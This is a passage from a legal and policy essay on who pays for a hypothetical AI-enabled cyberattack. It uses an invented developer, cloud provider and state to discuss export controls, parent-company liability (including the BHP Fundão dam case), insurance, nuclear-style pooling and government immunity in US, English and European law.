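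These payments affect the government's responsibility. A state that permits a risky sale because it thinks the danger is small may be making a reasonable judgement. If it also takes a quarter of the money, it has a reason to want the danger to be small, and a stronger duty to help if its judgement is wrong.

Cloud providers have fewer duties than chip makers, because renting out a chip in a data centre generally isn't an export. A Chinese company that can't buy a chip may be able to rent the same one in another country. In May 2025 the US Commerce Department warned providers that they might need a licence if they knew a customer would train a model for weapons of mass destruction or for certain countries' military intelligence. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to bring remote access under the export laws.

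Rules on identifying customers have made less progress. In January 2024 the department proposed requiring American cloud providers to verify their foreign customers' identities and report any who trained a large model that could assist cyberattacks. Trump revoked the order behind the reporting requirement a year later, before the department had finalized the rule. California's legislature passed a bill, SB 1047, that covered domestic customers too. Anyone who rented out enough compute to train a frontier model would have had to ask about the customer's identity and business purpose, and be able to shut the work down. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024.

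These export rules mainly concern who the customer is and where the chips go. If F is a respectable company in P's own country, P can comply with all of them without learning whether F has ever tested a model.

### Surveillance, secrets and other suppliers

Sastry and colleagues warn that controlling compute could threaten personal privacy. If P had to inspect everything on its machines, it would see medical records, private messages and journalists' files, nearly all of which have nothing to do with frontier AI. They recommend leaving small-scale computing alone, developing checks that protect privacy, and adding legal safeguards against abuse. Limiting the rule to very large training runs would solve most of this problem for ordinary customers, but it would miss small, specialised models with dangerous abilities.

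Commercial secrecy is harder to protect, because some cloud providers, such as Google, compete with their own customers. If F had to show such a provider its training methods, it might be giving them to a rival. An independent evaluator could examine the model instead and tell the provider only whether F had completed the required tests. This would also avoid giving P, an unelected private company, the power to decide which models are safe enough to build.

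The last objection is that F would go to another provider. Suppose P would lose $10 million in profit by cutting F off after the engineer's report, and that there is a chance s that this prevents the release altogether. Preventing the release would spare people an expected loss of $2 billion but deprive them of a model worth $1 billion. The expected gain from cutting F off is therefore s times $1 billion, which exceeds P's lost profit if s is more than 1%. The objection succeeds only if F is almost certain to find another provider.

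Doubt about the engineer's report changes the result far more than a rival supplier does. If there is only an even chance that the engineer is right, the expected loss falls to $1 billion, the same as the model's value, and permanently cutting F off has no net benefit. P should therefore suspend the account and check the report before deciding whether to cut F off permanently, as long as it can check quickly.

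A better argument against export controls is that they can push the excluded country to build its own supply chain. Sastry and colleagues list this "decoupling", along with smuggling and evasion, among the ways that controls can fail. A ban may slow Chinese developers for some years while giving Chinese chip makers a protected market. The United States would then have less influence over both. Whether the delay is worth that loss depends on how the United States uses the time, and a government that restricts its rivals' access to chips but places no requirements on its own developers is using it badly.

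So few companies supply frontier compute that they could leave F with almost no other source if they jointly refused to supply it. But competitors who agree to boycott a customer may break antitrust law, even if their motives are good. S can require the same checks from every supplier in its territory without this antitrust risk, so "F would have gone elsewhere" is a weaker excuse for S than for P.

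## Who pays when ownership is spread out or the developer cannot pay?

If Firm F has $5 billion and the victims have lost $20 billion, F's owners usually don't have to pay the other $15 billion. However, an owner that helped to run the company may be liable.

### Who owns the frontier developers?

Ramakrishnan notes that several leading developers partner closely with a few cloud companies, such as Amazon and Microsoft. These companies often own shares in the developers too. When OpenAI reorganised in October 2025, Microsoft held about 27% of it, the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation held about 26%, and employees and other investors held the rest, though later funding rounds have changed these figures. Anthropic's owners include its founders and staff, Amazon, Google, investment funds and, since its shares began trading in 2026, members of the public. Nvidia, which sells chips to both OpenAI and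 Anthropic, has invested in both, as have state funds from the Gulf. Google DeepMind is wholly owned by Alphabet, a publicly traded company.

A share of a company's profits may come with little or no power over it. In early 2025 Google owned 14% of Anthropic but had no votes and no seat on the board. The OpenAI Foundation owned slightly less of OpenAI than Microsoft did, yet it appoints the directors. Mark Zuckerberg owns about 13% of Meta but casts about 60% of the votes, because most of his shares carry ten votes each. A pensioner whose fund holds Meta shares gains a little if Meta's AI succeeds, but she cannot stop a training run, so it would be hard to blame her for one.

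### What shareholders can lose

Suppose F's 1,000 investors each paid $100,000 for 0.05% of the company, so that together they own half of it. Under limited liability, each can lose no more than that $100,000, however large the victims' claims are. Without this rule, few people would risk buying a small stake in a company they couldn't supervise.

In 1991 the law professors Henry Hansmann and Reinier Kraakman proposed ending limited liability for torts and making shareholders pay in proportion to their stakes. California had a rule of this kind until 1931. Under the proposal, each of F's investors would owe $7.5 million, or 75 times what she put in. That would give her a strong reason to ask about safety tests before investing. But many investors couldn't pay, and rich ones might sell their shares to people with no assets to collect.

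Courts sometimes make owners pay a company's debts, which lawyers call piercing the corporate veil. They do it when the owners have abused the company, for example by treating its bank account as their own. They usually won't do it just because the company has too little money. In 1966 New York's highest court considered a man who had divided his taxi business among ten companies, each with two cabs and the minimum insurance. One of the cabs had run over a pedestrian. The court refused to make the owner pay merely because the company couldn't, though it let the pedestrian try to show that the owner had run the business as his own.

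F is a real business with $5 billion, so its investors are probably safe. They would be less safe if F had moved the model into a subsidiary with $1 million just before publishing the weights.

### When an owner is liable for its own conduct

An owner can also be liable for its own conduct, in which case victims don't need to pierce the corporate veil. In *United States v. Bestfoods* (1998), the American government wanted a parent company to pay for cleaning up its subsidiary's chemical plant in Michigan. The Supreme Court held that a parent is liable if it ran the polluting plant itself, but not merely because it owned and controlled the subsidiary. Having directors on both boards isn't enough to show that the parent ran the plant, because courts presume that those directors act for the subsidiary when they do its business. The Court was more interested in an employee of the parent who held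 no post at the subsidiary but had played a prominent part in the plant's environmental affairs.

The UK Supreme Court took a similar approach to negligence in *Vedanta v. Lungowe* (2019). Zambian villagers sued a copper mine's British parent, Vedanta, as well as the local company, alleging that the mine had poisoned their water. The court allowed the case to proceed. Whether Vedanta owed the villagers a duty of care depended on how far it had taken over, supervised or advised on the running of the mine. A parent might also owe a duty if it publicly claimed to supervise its subsidiaries but didn't. The parties settled in 2021, so no court decided whether Vedanta had been negligent.

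Neither case requires a majority shareholding. If P owned a fifth of F and P's engineers decided which safety tests F could skip, P could be liable for that decision, but it could also be liable if it owned no shares.

### The Fundão dam

On 5 November 2015 the Fundão dam in south-east Brazil collapsed and released more than 40 million cubic metres of waste from an iron ore mine. The waste killed 19 people, destroyed the village of Bento Rodrigues and flowed over 600 km to the Atlantic. Samarco, a Brazilian company, owned and operated the dam. The mining companies BHP and Vale each owned half of Samarco.

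More than 600,000 Brazilian people, businesses and public bodies sued BHP in England, where one of its two parent companies was based. A judge threw out the claims in 2020, but the Court of Appeal revived them in 2022. After a five-month trial, O'Farrell (2025), in *Município de Mariana v BHP*, held BHP liable under Brazilian law.

Brazil's environmental law makes polluters strictly liable and defines a polluter as anyone directly or indirectly responsible for the polluting activity. Brazilian courts consider who controlled, took part in, financed or profited from the activity. Both sides accepted that being a controlling shareholder isn't enough by itself to create liability. O'Farrell thought an owner that only voted on matters such as strategy and dividends probably wouldn't be responsible for the dam, but one involved in detailed business decisions could be.

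BHP called Samarco a "non-controlled" joint venture. The evidence suggested otherwise:

- **Appointments.** BHP and Vale chose every member of Samarco's board, and the board chose the chief executive. BHP also had people on the committees that dealt with operations and the dam.
- **Spending.** In October 2005 BHP's own board approved $589 million for an expansion of Samarco. Samarco's board approved the project the next day, and a BHP witness agreed that BHP's representatives couldn't have voted for it otherwise.
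- **Risk.** Samarco had no internal auditors and relied on its owners for audits. From 2013 BHP made its own assessments of Samarco's risks, and it gave one of its managers responsibility for the risk that the dam would fail.
- **Profit.** Samarco earned BHP about $500 million a year on average.

O'Farrell also found BHP at fault, which would have made it liable even without the environmental law. The dam's drains had failed, and wet, weak waste had collected where the design called for dry sand. By August 2014 part of the dam was cracking and leaking. Engineers had repeatedly recommended studying whether the waste might liquefy, or suddenly flow like a liquid, but nobody had done a credible study, and the dam kept getting higher. A consultant had certified the dam as stable, but O'Farrell held that BHP couldn't rely on certificates with such obvious flaws. A state licence didn't excuse BHP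 either, since the agency that issued licences had no expertise in dam safety.

In a later ruling on costs in *Município de Mariana v BHP*, O'Farrell (2026) noted that the claimants had failed to show any liability under Brazil's company law for abuse of power by controlling shareholders. She still ordered BHP to pay 90% of their costs of the first trial, although she called the £189 million they claimed "extraordinarily high".

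BHP then asked for permission to appeal. English courts treat foreign law as a question of fact, and appeal judges rarely disturb a trial judge's findings of fact. Clifford Chance's *Court of Appeal refuses BHP permission to appeal liability finding* (2026) explains that BHP therefore had to show that the trial judge's conclusions were plainly wrong. On 6 May 2026 the Court of Appeal refused permission on the liability grounds. Gazeta's *Tragédia de Mariana* cites the claimants' lawyers as saying that BHP has now used up its ordinary appeals and that the exceptional procedure for reopening a final decision rarely succeeds.

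The court hasn't yet awarded any damages. Swissinfo's *Vítimas de tragédia em Mariana esperam justiça por 'um crime muito grande'* reports that the claimants' lawyers expect the compensation trial to run from April to December 2027, with closing arguments in March 2028, more than 12 years after the collapse. About 380,000 claimants remain, because others accepted compensation in Brazil. Law360's *Pogust-BGI Dispute Threatens £36B Dam Trial Prep, BHP Says* describes two law firms' dispute over who would run the case. BHP said the dispute had disrupted preparations. *Disputa de advogados de atingidos deixa conta milionária em Londres* (Parreiras, 2026) reports that the High Court kept the original firm in October 2026.

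### Would an AI investor be liable like BHP?

An ordinary investor in F has almost none of BHP's power. She can't choose directors, veto a training run or read the test results. She resembles BHP only in having provided money and hoped to profit, which are two of the factors in Brazilian law. But O'Farrell's judgment rested heavily on BHP's control and participation, so it gives little support to a claim against someone who only invested.

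A large partner might look more like BHP. Suppose P owned a fifth of F, chose two of its directors, had a veto over any training run costing more than $50 million and sat on a committee that reviewed models before release. P couldn't force F to do anything, but it could refuse its approval. BHP was in a similar position at Samarco, where it could refuse but couldn't force much without Vale's agreement.

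O'Farrell's decision is a weak precedent for such a case because she applied Brazilian environmental law. That law also prevents a polluter from blaming the acts of third parties, so the criminal's choice would be no defence under it, but the rule applies to pollution and not to cyberattacks. In an ordinary English negligence case, a court would start from *Vedanta*.

Under these rules, an investor that oversees safety is in danger mainly if it learns of a problem and does nothing. BHP's audits helped to prove that it was involved in running Samarco, but the finding of fault depended on what BHP did with its knowledge. P therefore has little to fear if it reads a bad test result and stops the release. A lawyer might still advise P to give up its seat on the safety committee, because the seat could help to prove involvement, and so the rules can seem to punish investors for overseeing safety.

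### Dividing $20 billion

Suppose a court holds both F and P liable for the attack, and assigns 60% of the fault to the criminal, 30% to F and 10% to P. The criminal has no money, F has $5 billion and P has plenty. Damages have to add up to the loss, even if moral responsibility does not come in shares of a fixed total.

Under joint and several liability, the victims can recover the whole loss from any defendant, who may then ask the others to contribute. Brazil applies this rule to polluters, so BHP could owe the claimants the whole loss even though it owned only half of Samarco. BHP and Vale agreed in July 2024 to split any damages equally. Under proportionate liability, each defendant pays only its own share. When dividing the loss, some courts leave out a criminal whom the defendants should have guarded against, which would raise F's share to 75% and P's to 25%.

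| Rule | F pays | P pays | Victims bear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint and several liability | $5 billion | $15 billion | $0 |
| Proportionate shares | $5 billion | $2 billion | $13 billion |
| Proportionate, criminal left out | $5 billion | $5 billion | $10 billion |

California keeps joint and several liability for economic losses, but many other American states have limited or abolished it.

Somebody must bear what F and the criminal can't pay, and P, unlike the victims, was careless. That is the case for charging P three-quarters of the loss for a tenth of the fault, though it seems harsh. Joint liability also gives P a reason to check beforehand that F is insured, but P might refuse to serve small developers because it would end up paying for their mistakes.

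### When nobody can identify the model

The victims may be able to prove that the criminal used an open-weight model but not who developed it. Normally they would then lose against every developer, but courts have relaxed this rule for two groups of patients.

Between the 1940s and 1971, American doctors prescribed the drug DES to prevent miscarriages. Some daughters of women who took it later developed cancer. About 200 companies had made the drug, and few families could say which one had made the mother's pills. In *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980), California's Supreme Court allowed a daughter to sue companies that together had a substantial share of the market. Each would pay in proportion to its sales unless it could prove that it hadn't made the pills her mother took.

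Suppose the criminal used one of four open-weight models, and F's accounts for 40% of downloads. Under *Sindell*, F would owe $8 billion. But the makers of DES all used the same formula, so their pills were equally dangerous, while AI models differ greatly. If a download of F's model was twice as likely to lead to an attack as a download of any other, F's share of the risk would be 57%, and a matching share of the damages would be $11.4 billion.

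Over thousands of DES cases, each company would also end up paying for roughly the harm it had caused. After a single attack, however, three of the four developers would pay for something they had no part in. Dividing liability by market share would make more sense for thousands of small frauds committed with several similar models.

English law makes a different exception for mesothelioma, a cancer caused by asbestos. A worker may have breathed in fibres at several jobs, and scientists can't establish which employer's asbestos caused the disease. In *Fairchild v. Glenhaven* (2002), the House of Lords held that a worker could establish each employer's liability by showing that it had carelessly and materially increased the risk. In 2006 the Lords decided that each employer should pay only in proportion to the risk it had created, but Parliament promptly restored joint and several liability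 for mesothelioma.

If a court applied *Fairchild* with full liability, a developer with 1% of downloads could owe $20 billion. English judges have kept the *Fairchild* exception narrow, and might treat missing computer records as an ordinary lack of evidence, unlike a limit of medical science. Dividing the loss in proportion to the risk each careless developer created seems fairer. Neither *Fairchild* nor *Sindell* would justify making a developer pay if it had taken reasonable care. A company that runs a closed model could use its records to show the attack didn't come from its system, so a rule like *Sindell* would give it a reason to keep them.

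### Why F would skip the precaution

Under the Hand formula, F would be negligent to skip the $60 million precaution that removes 80% of the risk. But F can't lose more than the $5 billion it has, and a 1 in 200 chance of losing that is an expected loss of $25 million. The precaution would reduce this loss by 80%, saving F $20 million, which is less than the precaution costs. F is therefore better off skipping it, even if courts are certain to hold F liable.

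The American economist Steven Shavell called this the judgment-proof problem in 1986. Strict liability doesn't solve it, because a court can't collect money that F doesn't have. F would need at least $15 billion of assets before the precaution paid for itself under strict liability, but $12 billion would be enough under negligence, because a careful F would then owe nothing even if the attack happened.

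The largest developers are worth far more than F, so the threat of a $20 billion judgment should worry them. But much of their value depends on investors' expectations, and a disaster could destroy that value in a day. If an attack cost hundreds of billions, as Amodei fears, even a very rich company would be in F's position. Hyperdimensional's *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)* adds that catastrophic losses are so extreme that managers tend to put them out of their minds instead of paying to prevent them.

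### Compulsory insurance

State S could require F to buy insurance before releasing a model, as most countries require of drivers. Weil mentions insurance requirements as a possible part of a federal liability law. Suppose F must buy $10 billion of cover, which pays out once F has spent its own $5 billion. A fair premium would be $50 million without the precaution and $10 million with it. The precaution would then save F $40 million in premiums and $20 million in its own expected losses, which together equal its $60 million cost. Any cover above $10 billion would make the precaution worthwhile for F, but compensating the victims in full would require $15 billion of cover.

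This works only if the insurer can tell whether F took the precaution. If every developer pays the same premium, F saves nothing by being careful. A good insurer would therefore inspect F's tests before the release, much as a regulator would, but with its own money at stake.

It is less clear that anyone would sell the policy. Insurers set prices using past claims, and there are few so far. They also prefer risks that don't all happen at once, whereas one widely used model could cause thousands of claims in a week. Many cyber policies exclude attacks by hostile states, so the insurance might not pay out in one of the worst cases. If S required cover that nobody offered, it would in effect ban the model.

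### Punitive damages for near misses

Weil proposes another solution in *Closing the AI Accountability Gap*. Courts award punitive damages, on top of compensation, to punish a defendant and deter others. Weil would use them when an AI system does modest harm in a way that suggests it could have done far more, so that the developer pays for the larger risk while it still has money.

The $15 billion that F could not pay has an expected cost of $75 million. Suppose there is also a 1 in 10 chance that F's model will first cause a smaller incident, with $10 million of damage, that reveals the same weakness. If a court then added $750 million in punitive damages, which F could afford, F's expected payments would rise by $75 million. Its expected losses from the attack and the punitive damages would total $100 million. If the precaution made both the attack and the smaller incident 80% less likely,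 it would save F an expected $80 million, and F would take it.

The attack on Hugging Face might be a suitable case, since it suggested that similar agents could do much worse. But a jury would have to estimate the chance of a disaster that never happened, and F would have a strong incentive to hide its near misses. American law is also an obstacle. Most states allow punitive damages only for conduct worse than carelessness, and the US Supreme Court said in 2003 that few awards above nine times the compensation would be constitutional. The award against F would be 75 times the compensation. Legislators could change the states' rule but not the constitutional limit. The proposal also would not address a danger that gives no sign before the catastrophe.

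### The nuclear model

The United States faced a similar problem with nuclear power in the 1950s. Insurers wouldn't cover the largest possible accident, and companies wouldn't build reactors without protection from lawsuits. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 offered them a bargain, which Congress has since revised and extended to 2065.

The operator of a large reactor must buy all the private insurance available, now about $500 million for each site. If an accident costs more, the operators of all the large reactors contribute up to about $166 million per reactor. With about 95 reactors, these contributions could total roughly $16 billion. In a serious accident, the operators give up many of their defences, so victims don't have to prove negligence. In return, the law caps the industry's liability at the total available from the insurance and contributions. The insurance also covers the companies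 that designed and supplied the reactor. If damages exceed the cap, Congress has promised only to consider what more to do.

Hyperdimensional suggests that collective insurance of this kind might eventually cover catastrophic AI risks, once people understand them better. A fund as large as the nuclear one would pay most of the losses in the invented case, leaving nearly $4 billion uncovered. But the AI industry has only a handful of frontier developers to share the cost. If F belonged to a pool of five, the other four would each have to pay $3.75 billion to cover what F couldn't.

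Such a pool would help the victims without making F more careful, since F would still lose only its own $5 billion. But F's precaution would save the other members a total of $60 million, so they would have a reason to refuse F entry without it or to help pay for it. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, the nuclear companies created an organisation to inspect one another's plants, because an accident at one could ruin them all. AI developers might do the same, though F would be reluctant to open its laboratory to competitors, and a foreign developer could stay out of the pool.

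The cap is harder to defend than the pool. It lets developers ignore any loss above it, and losses that large may be most of the danger from AI. If S copied the nuclear scheme closely, the cap would also protect chip maker C and P. S might accept a cap to persuade companies to join, but victims or taxpayers would then bear the losses above it. S could at least charge developers in advance for that protection, as a private insurer would, and refuse it to those that hadn't tested their models.

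## Can people hold their own government liable for failing to intervene?

When firm F runs out of money, the victims may sue state S, which could have stopped the training run and can raise taxes to compensate them. In the United States they would almost certainly lose. In England they would probably lose too, unless S had left them worse off than if it had done nothing. Their chances are better under European human rights law, though mainly if the attack killed people, and even then the compensation would be small.

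### Why Americans usually lose

Nobody could sue an English king in his own courts without his permission. American governments kept this protection, called sovereign immunity, after independence. Congress gave broad permission to sue the federal government in 1946, when it passed the Federal Tort Claims Act. Sisk (2025) explains in *Immunity for Imaginary Policy in Tort Claims Against the Federal Government* that the act makes the government liable for its employees' torts on the same terms as a private person in similar circumstances. Thousands of people receive compensation under the act each year, and the annual total is approaching $1 billion.

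The act works well for a pedestrian hit by a postal van, but F's victims would struggle to find a private person in S's position, because private people don't license AI models. The nearest comparison is a bystander who could have stopped F, and bystanders usually have no duty to intervene. The victims would also have to show that an official was careless, since the act doesn't allow strict liability, and they couldn't sue Congress for failing to pass a law.

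Even proof of carelessness may not be enough, because the act excludes claims based on a "discretionary function". In the leading case, Kevan Berkovitz took a dose of oral polio vaccine in 1979, at two months old. Within a month he had polio, which left him almost completely paralysed. His family sued the government for licensing the vaccine and approving the release of the batch his dose came from.

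The Supreme Court's 1988 opinion, available on FindLaw, sets out a two-part test. The government isn't immune if a law or regulation required an official to take a specific action and she didn't take it. If she had a choice, the government is immune when the choice was the kind that involves public policy, even if she chose badly. The family alleged that officials had licensed the vaccine without receiving legally required test data. The Court allowed that claim to proceed because officials had no right to skip the step. But it said the government would be immune for deciding in general how to check batches. Four years earlier, it had protected the aviation regulator's decision to spot-check aircraft instead of inspecting them all, since the regulator had to decide how to use limited resources.

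The Court left open a third possibility, that officials had looked at the data and wrongly concluded that the vaccine met the standard. The government's immunity would then depend on whether they had applied an objective scientific standard or made a policy judgement. That question would often be central for AI. There is no agreed scientific limit on how good at hacking a model may be, so if S's officials decided that F's model was safe enough, a court would probably treat that as a policy judgement.

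S's liability could therefore depend on one word in a statute. If the law says that S's AI office "must" see the results of a hacking test before F releases a model, and the office approves the release without them, S may have to pay. If the law says the office "may" ask for the results, S is almost certainly immune.

The exception also covers routine supervision. In the U.S. Supreme Court's *U.S. v. Gaubert* (1991), a shareholder in an insolvent savings and loan association, a kind of bank, complained that federal regulators had negligently supervised its directors and involved themselves in its daily business. The Court held that the regulators' day-to-day decisions could be policy choices too. When the rules give officials a choice, courts presume they made it on policy grounds. Immunity depends on whether the officials' actions are "susceptible to policy analysis", not on what the officials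 were thinking. So S might be immune even if its officials had worked inside F every day and advised it on which models to release.

### The goat and the imaginary policy

Lower courts have read that phrase broadly. Sisk's main example is a 370-pound mountain goat that menaced hikers in Olympic National Park in Washington State. Park staff wrote to each other about the goat for four years, and one warned that it might be only a matter of time before someone got hurt. In 2010 it gored a hiker, Robert Boardman, and stood over him while he bled to death.

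When his widow sued, park officials declared that mountain goats were an attraction for visitors. The species wasn't native to the park, and the park's manual allowed staff to eradicate non-native animals that endangered the public. An appeal court still dismissed the case in 2015, because a policy could have explained the staff's inaction, whether or not it did. One judge who agreed with the result worried that the case law had "gone off the rails".

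Sisk argues that the courts have misread the act, which protects only decisions "based upon" a discretionary function. He thinks those words require that someone actually made a policy judgement. The government won 69 of the 78 cases he counted under the looser approach. That may overstate how often such claims fail, since the government has good reason to settle the ones it expects to lose.

Suppose S's AI office received a report that F's model was dangerous and filed it without reading it. S's lawyers could later say that S had wanted to encourage innovation, and most courts would accept this. On Sisk's interpretation, S would have to show that someone had actually weighed innovation against the danger. He seems right, because the exception exists to stop judges from second-guessing policy decisions, and here nobody made one. His interpretation would also give officials a reason to read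 such reports.

### No constitutional right to protection

Victims could instead bring a constitutional claim. In *DeShaney v. Winnebago County* (1989), social workers in Wisconsin received repeated reports that a man was beating his son, Joshua. They briefly took the boy into care, returned him to his father and then recorded further suspicious injuries without removing him again. In 1984 the father beat Joshua, then aged four, so badly that he suffered permanent brain damage.

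The Supreme Court held by six votes to three that the county hadn't violated Joshua's rights. The Constitution stops the state from depriving people of life or liberty without due process of law, but it doesn't require the state to protect them from each other. The state must protect prisoners and others it holds in custody, because it has taken away their ability to look after themselves. But the Court reasoned that the county, by returning Joshua to his father, had left him no worse off than if it had never helped.

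Since *DeShaney*, many lower courts have recognised an exception for dangers that the state itself creates or increases. They usually require conduct that "shocks the conscience" and a threat to a particular person or small group. S's failure to regulate F would satisfy neither requirement, because it exposed all 50 million citizens to a small risk. *DeShaney* doesn't prevent a legislature from creating a right to compensation, but many American states have kept an exception for discretionary decisions in their own tort claims laws.

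### The nuclear tests in Nevada

Between 1951 and 1962 the United States exploded about 100 nuclear bombs above ground in the Nevada desert. The wind carried fallout over towns in Nevada, Utah and Arizona, where officials told residents there was no danger. Nearly 1,200 people later sued over cancers and deaths they blamed on the tests.

In *Allen v. United States* (1984), a federal judge in Utah tried 24 of the claims as samples and decided ten in the claimants' favour. He found that officials had been negligent in failing to measure people's exposure properly, warn them and tell them about simple precautions, but he didn't question the decision to test the bombs. In 1987 an appeal court reversed his decision because it thought that planning a safety programme, including what to tell the public, was also a policy choice. One of the appeal judges agreed reluctantly, remarking that many Americans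 would be surprised that the rule that the king can do no wrong still applied 200 years after they had thrown out George III.

In the Radiation Exposure Compensation Act of 1990, Congress apologised to the victims and offered $50,000 to people who had lived in certain counties during the tests and later developed one of a list of diseases. Uranium miners and people who had worked at the tests could claim larger sums. Nobody had to prove that fallout had caused their cancer, which would usually have been impossible. The programme paid out more than $2.5 billion before it lapsed in 2024. A year later Congress revived it, raised the payment for people downwind to $100,000 and extended it to more places, including New Mexico, where the first atomic bomb exploded in 1945.

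The United States thus accepted responsibility for the harm without ever being liable for it. S could do the same after an AI attack, and it could help people who could never prove which model the criminal had used. But the first payments came about 30 years after the last above-ground test in Nevada, too late for many victims, and they depended on the goodwill of Congress. If the government is immune even for bombs it exploded itself, an American court is very unlikely to make it pay for letting a private company train a model.

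### Making matters worse in England

English public authorities have no general immunity from negligence claims, so courts apply the same rules to them as to private people. These rules still protect S, because nobody has a general duty to rescue a stranger. The UK Supreme Court's *Tindall v Chief Constable of Thames Valley Police and another* (2024) explains the distinction between making matters worse and failing to make them better.

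In March 2014 Martin Kendall skidded on black ice and rolled his car. While he waited for help he tried to warn other drivers. The police arrived, put up a "slow" sign and cleared the debris, and Kendall left in an ambulance. The police then took down their sign and drove away without doing anything about the ice. About 20 minutes later another car skidded on the ice and hit Malcolm Tindall's, killing both drivers.

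The judges called the officers' failure a serious dereliction of their duty to society, but unanimously rejected Mrs Tindall's claim. A court must compare what happened with what would have happened if the defendant had "done nothing at all". In one earlier case, firefighters turned off a building's sprinklers and the fire spread, so they had to pay. In another, firefighters failed to find working hydrants in time to save a chapel, but they owed nothing because it would also have burned down if they had never come.

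The police in *Tindall* had arguably made matters worse, because Kendall would have gone on warning drivers if they had not come. The court accepted for the first time that someone can be liable for discouraging or preventing another person's rescue attempt. But the officers could be liable only if they knew, or had reason to know, that Kendall had been warning drivers, and they saw him only as an accident victim.

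A careless licence from S would probably not count as making matters worse, because F would have trained its model anyway if S had never set up a licensing office. Repealing a ban might not count either. In a 2004 case, a council had painted "slow" on a road before a dangerous crest and then let the word wear away. The House of Lords held that the council had no duty to repaint it, because drivers were no worse off than before the council painted it.

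S would be more likely to be liable if it gave people false reassurance. In a 2018 case, a hospital receptionist told a man with a head injury that he would wait four or five hours, although a nurse would have seen him within 30 minutes. He went home and suffered brain damage. The court held that the hospital had owed him a duty not to mislead him. Similarly, S might be liable if its AI office wrongly told a hospital that F's model couldn't affect the hospital's equipment, and patients died because the hospital took no precautions. S might also be liable if it ordered an independent tester to stop warning hospitals and gave no warning of its own.

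An authority can also take on a duty by promising to protect someone or, in limited circumstances, by controlling a dangerous person, as prison officers control inmates. S doesn't control F in that way merely because it could pass a law. There is a good reason for the rule, since authorities might stop helping if every imperfect attempt led to a lawsuit, but it gives people little protection against a state that never tries to help.

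### The European duty to protect life

The European Convention on Human Rights, which binds 46 countries, protects the right to life. The European Court of Human Rights has held since the 1990s that states must take reasonable steps to protect people's lives, as well as refrain from killing them. *Öneryıldız v. Turkey* (2004) shows how this duty can apply to dangerous technology.

Mr Öneryıldız lived with his family in a slum beside a rubbish tip in Istanbul. In May 1991 experts reported that the tip had no system to stop methane from building up and exploding. The authorities knew of the report but did nothing effective for almost two years. On 28 April 1993 the methane exploded, and a landslide of rubbish buried about ten homes and killed 39 people, including nine of his relatives.

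The court found that the authorities knew, or should have known, of a real and immediate risk to the residents' lives. It then held that a state must regulate dangerous activities, whether public or private, with rules on licensing, operation, safety and supervision. Turkey had such rules for rubbish tips but hadn't enforced them. The authorities could have installed a gas-removal system at reasonable cost, or at least told residents about the danger.

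Turkey objected that the residents had built their homes illegally. The court answered that officials had tolerated the slum for years and taxed its residents. Turkey had also failed to properly punish those responsible. Its courts had fined two mayors less than €10 each and suspended the fines.

An American court might well have protected the same officials from liability for how they chose to spend a limited budget. The European court gave the authorities some freedom to choose their methods, but required them to act on a danger that experts had described to them.

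### Harm that is spread out or far away

The victims in Istanbul lived next to the danger, whereas *Cannavacciuolo v. Italy* (2025) concerned pollution across 90 towns near Naples with about 2.9 million inhabitants. For decades criminals had dumped, buried and burned toxic waste there, often on private land. Italy argued that the residents hadn't proved that the pollution had made them ill.

The court held that they didn't have to. It found a "sufficiently serious, genuine and ascertainable" risk to life, and held that scientific uncertainty about the exact effects didn't excuse Italy, which had known about the problem since at least the early 1990s and had responded slowly and piecemeal. The court gave Italy two years to draw up a comprehensive plan. This decision would help F's victims, because the court held the state responsible for its own failure even though criminals had done the dumping.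 But the waste was already in the ground, whereas a model that hasn't been trained is only a possible danger.

*KlimaSeniorinnen v. Switzerland* (2024) dealt with harm further in the future. An association of more than 2,000 older Swiss women complained that their country was doing too little about climate change, which makes deadly heatwaves more common. The court agreed that Switzerland had violated the right to respect for private and family life, because it had set no proper budget for its emissions and had missed earlier targets. The court also rejected the argument that one small country's emissions make no difference. The association needed only to show that reasonable measures had a real prospect of reducing the harm.

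S couldn't easily excuse itself before this court by saying that the criminal would have found another country's model. The case is otherwise less helpful to F's victims. The court dismissed the complaints of four individual women because none had shown that climate change affected her severely enough. It allowed the association to sue largely because of special features of climate change. The judges could also measure Switzerland's efforts against a broad scientific consensus and agreed international goals, neither of which exists for frontier AI.

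In *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025) argue that the right to life nevertheless requires states to regulate AI that might cause human extinction. They rely on the precautionary principle, under which a lack of scientific certainty doesn't justify delaying measures against serious or irreversible harm. On their view, S couldn't defend itself by citing expert disagreement about the risk. But they acknowledge that lawyers dispute the principle's exact legal content. The principle would also need a threshold, because nearly every new technology has some chance of causing a disaster.

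Even if Druzin and colleagues are right, many victims would have no court that could hear their claims. The United States ratified a treaty protecting the right to life but declared that individuals can't enforce it directly in American courts. Britain's Human Rights Act lets people sue public authorities for breaching Convention rights, but not for failing to propose a law to Parliament. In Europe, judges usually award tens of thousands of euros for a death. A company that lost only money would have a much weaker claim there than a bereaved family.

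### Before training, after a warning and after an incident

Suppose S's AI office tests F's finished model and warns ministers that the model could shut down hospitals. The ministers do nothing. A criminal then uses the model against one hospital, and two patients die. The $20 billion attack follows six months later and kills more people. The table shows how each legal system would probably treat S, depending on the stage at which S failed to act.

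| Legal system | Before training | After the office's warning | After the first deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| American federal law | Immune | Immune, unless a rule required a specific response | The same |
| English negligence | No duty | No duty, unless S gave false reassurance, blocked a warning or promised protection | The same |
| European right to life | Perhaps a duty to have some rules, but a weak claim | A duty to take reasonable precautions | A strong claim, and a duty to investigate |

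In the United States and England, S's legal position barely changes as it learns more, although knowledge is one of the main conditions for moral blame. European law is closer to the moral view because it gives more weight to what S knew. Before training, the chance of an attack was 1 in 200, which a court might not call a real and immediate risk. Once S knew that the model could hack, the chance was 1 in 10, and S could have required F to delay the release. After the first deaths, S waited another six months, which would be very hard to explain.

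### Tolerating AI and promoting it

So far S has only tolerated F's work. Britain's approach to frontier AI has been fairly close to this. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman, 2025) describes how the British government told existing regulators in 2022 to deal with the uses of AI rather than the technology itself. In 2023 it set up an institute to monitor the risks and hosted the first international summit on AI safety, but it didn't regulate frontier development. The government elected in 2024 promised to fill the gap but hadn't done so when the paper was written. Britain did more than most countries by studying the dangers, but this also makes it harder for its government to claim it didn't know about them.

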